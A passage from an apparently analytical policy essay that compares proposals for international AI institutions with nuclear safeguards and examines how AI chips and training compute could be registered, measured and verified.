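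The two findings are not independent, because Belfield co-wrote the earlier paper and both works take their nuclear figures from a single 2019 source. Both also compare the most concentrated steps of chip production with dual-use nuclear items, although the specialised equipment on the trigger list would be a fairer match. Still, the concentration in chipmaking is real, and most of it has lasted into 2026.

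An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that supplies the data. Factories make the most advanced dies by printing tiny patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells the machines that do this. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype EUV light source, one component of such a machine, and says 90% of the prototype's parts are Chinese. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. The prototype produces 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes power and long-term stability as major engineering problems.

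China has also begun producing machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

Memory is a second bottleneck. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the three major suppliers have effectively sold out. The same work suggests that the best places to control production and to count it can differ. Four chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. But high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI products. An inspector could therefore estimate the number of AI chips better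 from shipments of this memory than from a factory's wafer output.

China's chip output is growing but is still much smaller than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and NVIDIA's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4% for 2026, even though it assumes Huawei will make two million chips.

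Much of Huawei's production has relied on foreign parts. People who took apart its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so outsiders can sometimes trace where a chip's components came from. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's chips will use foreign memory the company stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

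SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about logic dies, estimating that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI attributes the shortage to memory. Together, they imply that controls on logic manufacturing alone would not hold Huawei back for long if China solved its memory problem.

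Huawei accounts for a small share of global output, but Chinese companies are supplying a growing share of the AI chips used in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that they have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect their share to grow much further. But The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on NVIDIA chips, though they increasingly run them on Chinese ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips to run its models.

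A registry that covered NVIDIA and its suppliers would therefore still capture most new AI compute, but not every important training run. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier data centre two generations after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would need about a million H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is nominally close to that, although less mature software and scattered customers make it less useful than the total suggests. If China stayed outside the system, inspectors could account for well over 90% of the world's new compute and still miss the training of a frontier model.

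### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed design for chip-based institutions is Belfield's, written in September 2024 and posted in 2025. Three of its four parts have a fairly clear nuclear model.

| Institution | Model | Main job | Role of chip access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | National regulation of nuclear plants | Review large training runs and test models | Companies must comply in order to build up large stocks of advanced chips |
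| International AI Agency | IAEA | Set common standards, check compliance and share benefits | Its findings determine which states may import advanced chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Restrict exports of advanced chips | Members refuse large sales to states that the agency has not found compliant |
| US-led allied project | CERN and the F-35 fighter programme | Train frontier models jointly | The project gets first call on the newest chips |

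Domestic regulation would begin when a planned training run exceeded a compute threshold. Belfield uses 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Compute, which regulators can know in advance, is a substitute for the model's capabilities, which they would rather judge but often can't know until after training.

A company would first have to notify the government of a planned training run. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, much as nuclear operators must make a safety case for a plant. It would also have to protect its model from theft. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three of five on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level three is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors might inspect the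 largest sites. Finally, independent testers would examine the model, and a regulator might decide whether the company could release it.

The International AI Agency would make these national rules more alike and check that governments and companies followed them. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, with remote monitoring and data-centre inspections added later. He points out that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency's founding. The new agency would copy the IAEA's double mandate by promoting the benefits of AI as well as guarding against misuse.

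Belfield uses "safeguards" more broadly than the IAEA does, to include risk thresholds, model evaluations and protection against theft. His agency would therefore combine jobs that require different measurements and expertise. The four institutions divide the work between national and international levels, and between making rules, restricting trade and building models. They do not give accounting, evaluation and monitoring to separate bodies.

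The agency would probably also start without China. Belfield thinks espionage fears, wider hostility and Chinese objections to export controls make a membership of American allies more likely. The IAEA, by contrast, applies safeguards in nearly every country. The chip agency could check whether its members' declarations were correct but would have no right to inspect China's chip industry, their main rival.

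The Secure Chips Agreement would attach consequences to the agency's findings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and certain equipment to states without IAEA safeguards, and Belfield proposes a similar rule for large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Members would begin with a registry, which could rely at first on reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add a record of every holder of each chip, with random audits, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any chip that went missing. Later chips might contain features that confirm their location, limit how many can work together, or disable them if permission to use them is not maintained.

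The rule would exempt almost all computer hardware. Belfield cites an estimate that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. The rule would also stay effective for as long as chips improved quickly, because a state's stockpile of today's best chips, unlike a stockpile of enriched uranium, would soon be out of date.

He acknowledges that restrictions encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and that excluded countries may resent a division between those that can have the technology and those that cannot. Such resentment already affects the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese exports could make both problems worse. According to The Straits Times, Huawei is exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt. A country that failed the agency's checks could turn to Huawei, though for now it cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China.

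The last institution would build AI rather than oversee it. The United States, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of very large data centres. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a precedent for pooling money for equipment that no member could easily afford. But CERN's work has few military uses, so Belfield prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and which gave allies limited access in return for their contributions.

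He also compares the project to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations. Users could reach the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in member countries could receive the weights and offer access. The International AI Agency would monitor the project, the transfers of weights and the licence holders. In time the project might buy all the newest chips, and private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models.

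Belfield compares the project with a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and he accepts that the project could reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one. But it would simplify inspection, since one agency would have one main site to watch.

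Every part of the design depends on access to chips. Companies accept domestic rules because they need chips, states accept inspection for the same reason, and allies join the project partly to secure their supply. This shared dependence gives the institutions more power than they would have separately, but it also means they could fail together. If countries could buy good chips elsewhere, the agency would lose its main means of persuasion and the project would lose its privileged position. Nuclear governance functions depend less on one another; the CTBTO's sensors, for example, would still detect explosions if every export control collapsed.

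### Training as the physical stage

Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software. He accepts that a trained model is software but says the process of making one is not. If past trends continued, a training run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did. It would need tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips, and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He argues that governments could monitor and control a training run of that size, as they can with enrichment in centrifuges.

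This is a good answer for oversight before and during training. It does not address the argument that finished models can be copied, and Belfield does not claim that it does. Unlike the nuclear chain, the AI chain no longer has a countable object once its product becomes useful.

The answer also depends on continued scaling, meaning that developers keep getting better models by using more compute and data. Belfield calls this a key assumption and says the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if electricity were hard to concentrate in one place, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread training across many sites. In one experiment he cites, distributed training of a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. That delay would be a serious commercial disadvantage, but a government trying to avoid inspection might accept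 it.

More efficient algorithms are a problem even if scaling continues. Sastry and colleagues expect a capability that only the richest developers can afford at first to spread slowly to others with fewer chips. Controls on compute may therefore delay access to a capability without preventing it. A fixed compute threshold would also become less useful each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust it when tests show that a model matches an earlier model's performance with less compute.

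Under that arrangement, the body that counts compute would depend on the body that evaluates models to decide how much compute matters. The evaluator could publish a revised threshold without revealing company secrets about how any model works. The IAEA has an easier task because its threshold of 8 kg of plutonium does not need revising as algorithms improve.

### Iran and the limits of monitoring

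Good accounts of equipment may not prevent a crisis. Brundage (2025) made this argument in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, during the attacks on Iran in June 2025. Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2024 compute paper, supports an IAEA for AI, which he thinks would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral, expert judgement. In Iran, "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA largely had both and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions.

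Brundage considers chip supply easier to monitor than nuclear supply because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers, perhaps soon ten. The comparison is loose, since nuclear powers are states that have obtained weapons, not suppliers of equipment, but his main point does not depend on the comparison. An inspectorate can establish facts, but that does not settle what governments should do when a state refuses to follow the rules or when the rules do not cover the dispute.

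This is a reason to doubt that a chip registry would keep the peace, but not a reason to deny accounting its own institution. The IAEA does not enforce its own findings either, and the case of Iran shows that an accounting body can do much of its work while enforcement fails. Brundage himself thinks the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran might have prevented the crisis if it had remained in force. If so, the political bargain would deserve credit as well as the inspections that supported it.

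He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could follow large-scale enrichment more easily than they could tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question on which American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed. In AI, an agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the hundred or thousand largest. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature that was slowing down automated AI research, because the number and location of the company's chips could still match what it had declared.

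The time available to respond could be much shorter than in the nuclear case. The Iran agreement aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months and nobody yet knows which will matter most. Periodic visits to data centres would be too slow to catch the fastest changes. He suggests that AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing, if governments on all sides could trust them.

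## The view that boundaries are set by agreement

Critics of the nuclear comparison and supporters of compute governance disagree about chips, but both use the technology to decide where one institution's work should end and another's begin. A third group of writers thinks that governments decide this by negotiation, and that they did so for nuclear technology too. If they are right, AI's lack of a complete material chain makes agreement harder but not impossible.

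### How negotiators drew the nuclear lines

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the argument that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She writes that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is. The lines came from political, legal and technical negotiation, and from what governments learned in the process.

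The safeguards rules fit her account. Governments could have started full procedures at the mine, and the exception for submarine fuel, plainly a military use, exists because the negotiators allowed it.

The first plans for nuclear governance relied on a single organisation instead of dividing the work by function. After the Second World War, American officials proposed an international body that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States presented a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The present arrangement, with separate bodies for safeguards, exports and test detection, came later. Uranium's properties did not change during this time, so they cannot by themselves explain why governments ended up with several institutions instead of one.

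Röhrlich also thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed nobody could prevent it, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to shape the new world order. According to Röhrlich, states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

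This history shows that nuclear negotiators had choices, but they chose among measurable lines, such as a percentage of enrichment. AI negotiators have fewer such measurements to choose from.

The differences between the two fields may themselves be instructive. Hatz (2025) considers it useful to find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and found several uses of the comparison that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence and adapt them. Some treat old proposals for international control as evidence that governments can seriously consider radical ideas. Others look for mistakes to avoid. One study concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock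 in American dominance, and warns that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that does the same.

Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so her sample was less likely to include writers who saw little use in the comparison. Her finding is also about what researchers can learn. Negotiators may learn from a cautionary lesson that a design will fail, but not where to put the boundary instead.

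### Grouping functions by purpose

If governments can choose the boundaries, they need some basis for choosing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, identify eight possible international functions, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips. They then group functions that support one another and that existing organisations already combine. This gives four bodies:

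| Proposed body | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Little existing research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IAEA | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
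| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, a vaccine partnership; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that people could misuse |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN; ITER, a fusion research project | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The Governance Organization would combine jobs that nuclear governance keeps apart. Ho and colleagues assign it standards, monitoring and the control of inputs in their summary of functions.

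The four bodies would also need very different amounts of confidential information. A scientific commission could do much of its work from published research, as the IPCC does; a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Researchers at the Safety Project would need access to developers' models, which might allow them to copy the models or work out how to reproduce them. So the commission could operate on its own fairly easily, while the Safety Project would depend on agreements with the companies.

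Ho and colleagues do not claim their grouping is the best one. They suggest that the commission and the Safety Project could merge, or that the Collaborative could take over the Safety Project's research.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, also sort by purpose, but they identify seven models after reviewing 49 proposals: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Ho and colleagues have one organisation that sets standards and may also monitor them, while Maas and Villalobos separate coordination from enforcement and add a model for emergencies. The two groups wrote in the same year about much the same technology but divided its governance differently, as one would expect if the technology does not determine the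 division.

Even their fairly clear line between scientific and political consensus is easy to cross. A scientific body tries to establish what is happening without telling governments how to respond, while a political body helps governments agree on a response. One proposal they review would create a Global AI Observatory modelled on the IPCC. It would publish an annual report, but also keep a database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems. A body that began by summarising research would then also do some accounting and incident reporting.

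Maas and Villalobos leave open whether AI needs hybrid institutions with two mandates, like the IAEA. They also caution that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. States now often prefer to extend existing rules and institutions, and the United States has been moving towards nonbinding agreements.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

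*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws the main boundary between national and international oversight. National regulators would license and inspect companies. An International AI Organization would check the regulators, and would certify a country if its laws met international standards and it could reliably enforce them.

Their closest model is aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish states or ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The EU and China have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to reach these markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards.

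For AI, participating countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Countries would then enforce the rules by default, and a state that wanted to spare an offender would have to make a political effort to change them. But if a few countries with large markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

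The main reason for working through national regulators is secrecy. Countries with leading AI companies would not want an international inspectorate to learn how those companies build their models. Under this plan, their own regulators would deal with the companies, and the international body would need less access. Its staff could still learn sensitive techniques while writing technical standards.

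This design avoids some of the problems that copying creates for the boundary test. The object is a country's system of regulation, which auditors can examine, and the holder is its government. Neither disappears when someone copies a model. But the international body loses an important check that the IAEA has, since IAEA inspectors can verify a national authority's records by measuring the uranium themselves. An auditor who only examined a regulator might approve a well-written law and a well-staffed office without discovering that the office had overlooked a dangerous model.

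Trager and colleagues allow some exceptions. A country without the money or expertise for its own regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies directly, which would largely remove the division between national and international oversight in that country. The organisation might also track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would add accounting to its certification work.

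They also distinguish between civilian and military AI. They define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They want the two governed separately because arms control is slow and often fails, and they do not think civilian regulation should wait for it. Nuclear governance has a similar exclusion, since the recognised nuclear-weapon states have no obligation to put their weapons programmes under safeguards. But a bank and an army may use the same AI model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could still agree to regulate only civilian AI, but this would leave out systems that might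 be just as dangerous.

### Overlapping bodies

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. This would be less orderly than any of these plans. Climate governance works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and coalitions of cities.

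Klein and Patrick name four functions of AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. But they expect several institutions to work on each function, so they also distinguish institutions by membership. Some subjects need a body open to every state. Others may be manageable only among a few governments that trust one another or have the relevant technology. Some bodies would also have companies as formal members.

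This arrangement would let governments start where they already agree, without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Klein and Patrick describe its drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. A government that dislikes one institution's rules can turn to a friendlier one or found a rival. They regard cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can fragment governance.

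The IAEA already shares nuclear material accounting with Euratom and with the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, so overlap can work. But those bodies can compare measurements of the same material. If two AI institutions reached different conclusions about a model, they might have used different tests, and it would be harder to tell which was right.

### What governments were building in late 2026

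The United Nations has clearly separated one pair of jobs in AI governance. In a July 2026 speech published by the UN, Guterres said a new Scientific Panel would provide evidence about AI and that a Global Dialogue on AI Governance must give the world direction. Earlier remarks, also published by the UN, describe the panel as a group of 40 experts. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel presented its preliminary findings on the day the dialogue first met, and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

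This is close to the line that Maas and Villalobos draw between scientific and political consensus. It is also one of the easiest divisions to make, because a panel can assess evidence and a conference can discuss it even if neither has the right to enter a data centre or examine an unreleased model. The dialogue has at least widened participation. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at its first session had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

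At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these measures. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Testing, oversight and incident reporting are different governance functions, but Guterres presented them as parts of one framework and did not propose an institution for each.

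The September statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries leans further towards combining functions, since the body it describes would both set standards and verify compliance, as would Belfield's proposed agency. Some governments have specialised national testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but this leaves open who should test models on behalf of other countries.

France has promoted a separate initiative, the Paris Call. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Trager and colleagues would also use market access as an incentive, but only after an international organisation had checked a country's regulation. Finding out whether a company follows the principles it has signed would take an auditor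 of some kind.

At the same summit, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported giving governments, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that would cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency. A small state could then do part of the oversight through its contracts, without waiting for an international agency, if the company agreed to sell on those terms.

Apart from the UN's division between evidence and discussion, none of these initiatives assigns separate international functions to separate bodies. They look more like the early stages of the regime complex that Klein and Patrick predicted. Röhrlich describes governments and organisations competing to write the rules in the early nuclear age, and the UN, France and Britain's prime minister have all put themselves forward to write the rules for AI.

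The missing institutions are only weak evidence, because nuclear governance had no international agency for more than a decade after the first bombs. Governments have begun with talks and scientific reports, but this does not favour the third view either. A sceptic who thinks that AI cannot be inspected would also expect governments to begin this way, and then to go no further.

### Lines that someone can check

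A boundary set by agreement may not change what anyone does, because states can forbid an activity or assign its oversight to an agency and still have no way to tell whether it is happening. Ho and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where negotiations over verification failed. According to several works in Hatz's review, verification will also be difficult for AI, partly for the reasons that critics of the nuclear model give and partly because AI systems are opaque.

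One reply is that governments can make the boundaries easier to check. Hatz's review discusses a 2023 study by Baker of successes and failures in nuclear arms control. Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Another study in the review, by Hickey, draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Hickey thinks developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something to look for later.

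In forestry, people created the boundary between two kinds of wood almost entirely themselves. Wood from a well-managed forest can look exactly like wood from a badly managed one, so the Forest Stewardship Council relies on records and inspections to tell them apart. It uses what Trager and colleagues call chain-of-custody certification, in which certified wood may pass only between certified businesses. The work of maintaining the boundary is divided between institutions, with more than 40 organisations carrying out the audits and a single accreditation body overseeing those organisations.

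AI regulators could create similar records. Trager and colleagues suggest separate licences for companies, for large models and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report when someone trained a frontier model. A developer who wanted to hide a large training run would then have to leave it out of its own declarations and persuade the data centre to break the law.

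But model weights are harder to trace than wood, because a seller can keep a copy. Trager and colleagues point out that owners can mark digital files to show where they came from, but a mark helps only if an inspector sees the file. Baker's emphasis on chips makes the third view depend partly on the second, because the boundary that can be checked would again be in the hardware.

Political willingness also matters, because making restricted systems easy to recognise would help rivals as well as inspectors. A government that wanted to keep its options open might therefore refuse. Röhrlich's history suggests that states would settle for something weaker that they could all accept.

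Even a line that everyone accepts and can check may end up in the wrong place. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example of a training threshold. A year later, Belfield used 10^26, a hundred times as many. Both numbers are precise enough to put in a treaty, but Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on where to set the threshold first, who may change it, and on what evidence.

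## Compute accounting: whether chips can be tracked like nuclear material

A compute threshold is of little use unless someone can tell when a developer has crossed it. Compute accounting is meant to detect this, and it is the AI governance function that most resembles something the IAEA already does. One of its two tasks, tracking who holds AI chips, is a lot like accounting for nuclear fuel assemblies. But a threshold depends on the other task, checking what the chips have been used for, which is much harder.

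Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors attached. Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage worked on both papers. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the capacity of a set of chips and the second to its actual use.

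### The material balance

Nuclear accountants divide a plant into areas. For each area they compare the amount of material that should be there, according to the books, with the amount they find when they measure it. They call the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books show 110 kg. If staff then measure 109.4 kg, the plant has 0.6 kg unaccounted for.

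Whether a gap between the recorded and measured amounts is alarming depends on the form of the material. For separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no gap, so any gap means someone has to look for a mistake or a missing item. For powders and liquids, it expects a gap because every measurement has some error. The gap can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Accountants therefore calculate how large a gap measurement error alone could produce and compare the actual gap with that.

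Chips are countable items, so an inventory of them should balance exactly. A data centre that had 20,000 chips, received 5,000 and scrapped 1,000 should now have 24,000.

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, are different. Nobody can store an idle hour and use it later, so there is no opening or closing stock. Inspectors would instead compare the hours that the chips ran with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

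unaccounted chip-hours = active chip-hours − chip-hours explained by declared work

An electricity meter can supply the first number, but inspectors have to estimate the second. They should therefore expect a gap between the two even when everyone is honest, as they do with plutonium in solution.

### Why count chips

AI developers need more than chips, and Baker and colleagues compared six resources by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Both qualities would make accounting less intrusive, because inspectors can ignore most of the rest of the economy when a resource is specialised, and a bulky resource is harder to hide.

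| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Research and engineering staff | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Compute is the only resource that does well on both, though these are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. An algorithm may be very specialised but still fit on a memory stick. Electricity comes closest to compute, since large AI data centres often have their own substations. But power stations also supply other users, and a developer could spread its chips over many sites to make the demand less conspicuous. Water use varies widely, and some data centres use hardly any.

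### Registering chips

Belfield and others have proposed registers that would record each chip from the factory onwards. A register is a set of declarations, so inspectors would still have to check it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors pick chips at random and confirm where each one is and who owns it, at any point between manufacture and destruction. Users with only a few chips could be exempt. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to copy, or a company could show inspectors the same chip twice under different numbers. The register would not include chips sold before it opened, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

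Random checks work well against large diversions. If a company has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them (1%) elsewhere, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips.

Some checks might not need a visit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. By one estimate, a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates both this method and chip registers as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

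A register cannot reveal chips that nobody entered in it. This is the completeness problem again, and the proposed remedies are also used in nuclear inspection: satellite images, suppliers' records, inspections of suspicious sites and tips from informants. None is reliable alone. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, for example, but few companies have built one, and the state would have to trust the staff of the company it hired to keep the secret.

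Chips can be counted and have owners, which answers two questions of the boundary test. A chip register also does well on the other two, because inspectors can check the chips in person and the count would reveal little about how a company builds its models.

### Measuring what chips have done

A meter on the power supply to each server can show how many hours its chips were active, but not how much work they did. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that goes into useful work, can range from below 1% to about 90%. They describe three ways to deal with this.

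The first is to assume that the developer did its declared work efficiently. Inspectors would then calculate:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation, they will expect the work to have taken about 556,000 chip-hours. If the developer actually achieved 60%, the work took only 463,000 chip-hours, which leaves a sixth of the expected total for undeclared work. If it achieved only 40%, the work took 694,000 chip-hours, and 139,000 of them would be unaccounted for even though the developer was honest.

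Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors make a high estimate of utilisation, which leaves little room to hide work but makes false alarms more likely. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by helping inefficient developers improve, perhaps in return for payment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this help would be a form of technology transfer, which a government might not want to offer a rival.

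The second way is to estimate the total number of operations from the electricity used. Inspectors would record each chip's power use over time and multiply the total energy by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio varies with the type of calculation, the chip's temperature and wear, and the time the chip spends moving data to and from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also tends to repeat some calculations because this can be quicker than storing the results. The chips then perform more operations than the model needs, so inspectors would have to limit how much repetition a developer could claim.

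The third way relies on the particular pattern of rises and falls in power use and data traffic that a job produces. Inspectors could run the declared job on similar chips, record the pattern and look for it in the data centre's measurements. This would fail if a developer could finish the same job in fewer hours while keeping the pattern intact, and researchers have not yet established whether that is possible.

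Patterns in signals such as power and network traffic can already answer coarser questions. Ansari cites software that used them to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, and no published study gives an error rate for spotting training from power use alone.

Network sensors would provide more direct evidence. Large training jobs need chips to exchange data constantly, and a device on the cables could log a random sample of that traffic. Inspectors could compare the sample with what the declared job should have sent. But to capture all the traffic, the device would have to sit between individual chips, where the connections are proprietary and sometimes inside the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. A device between racks of servers is easier to install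 but misses much of the traffic. The data is also useless to inspectors if the developer encrypts it and keeps the key.

Either kind of sensor could be a spying device, so Baker and colleagues want the two sides to agree on one simple design, publish it and take random samples apart to check them. Giving each chip its own sensor would mean making and installing millions of them. It would be much cheaper to use one per rack, but the margin of error would be larger.

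### Re-running part of the work

All three methods start from the developer's account of what it did, so inspectors must also check that account. Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, but inspectors could repeat small parts of it. During training, the developer would save copies of the model weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector would later choose an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, process the same data with the same code, and check whether the result matched the later copy.

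The match may not be exact, because computers round off numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and many chips do not keep to a fixed order. Inspectors can remove these differences or work out how large they should be. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible when a finished model is answering questions, if the developer records the random settings and uses whole-number arithmetic.

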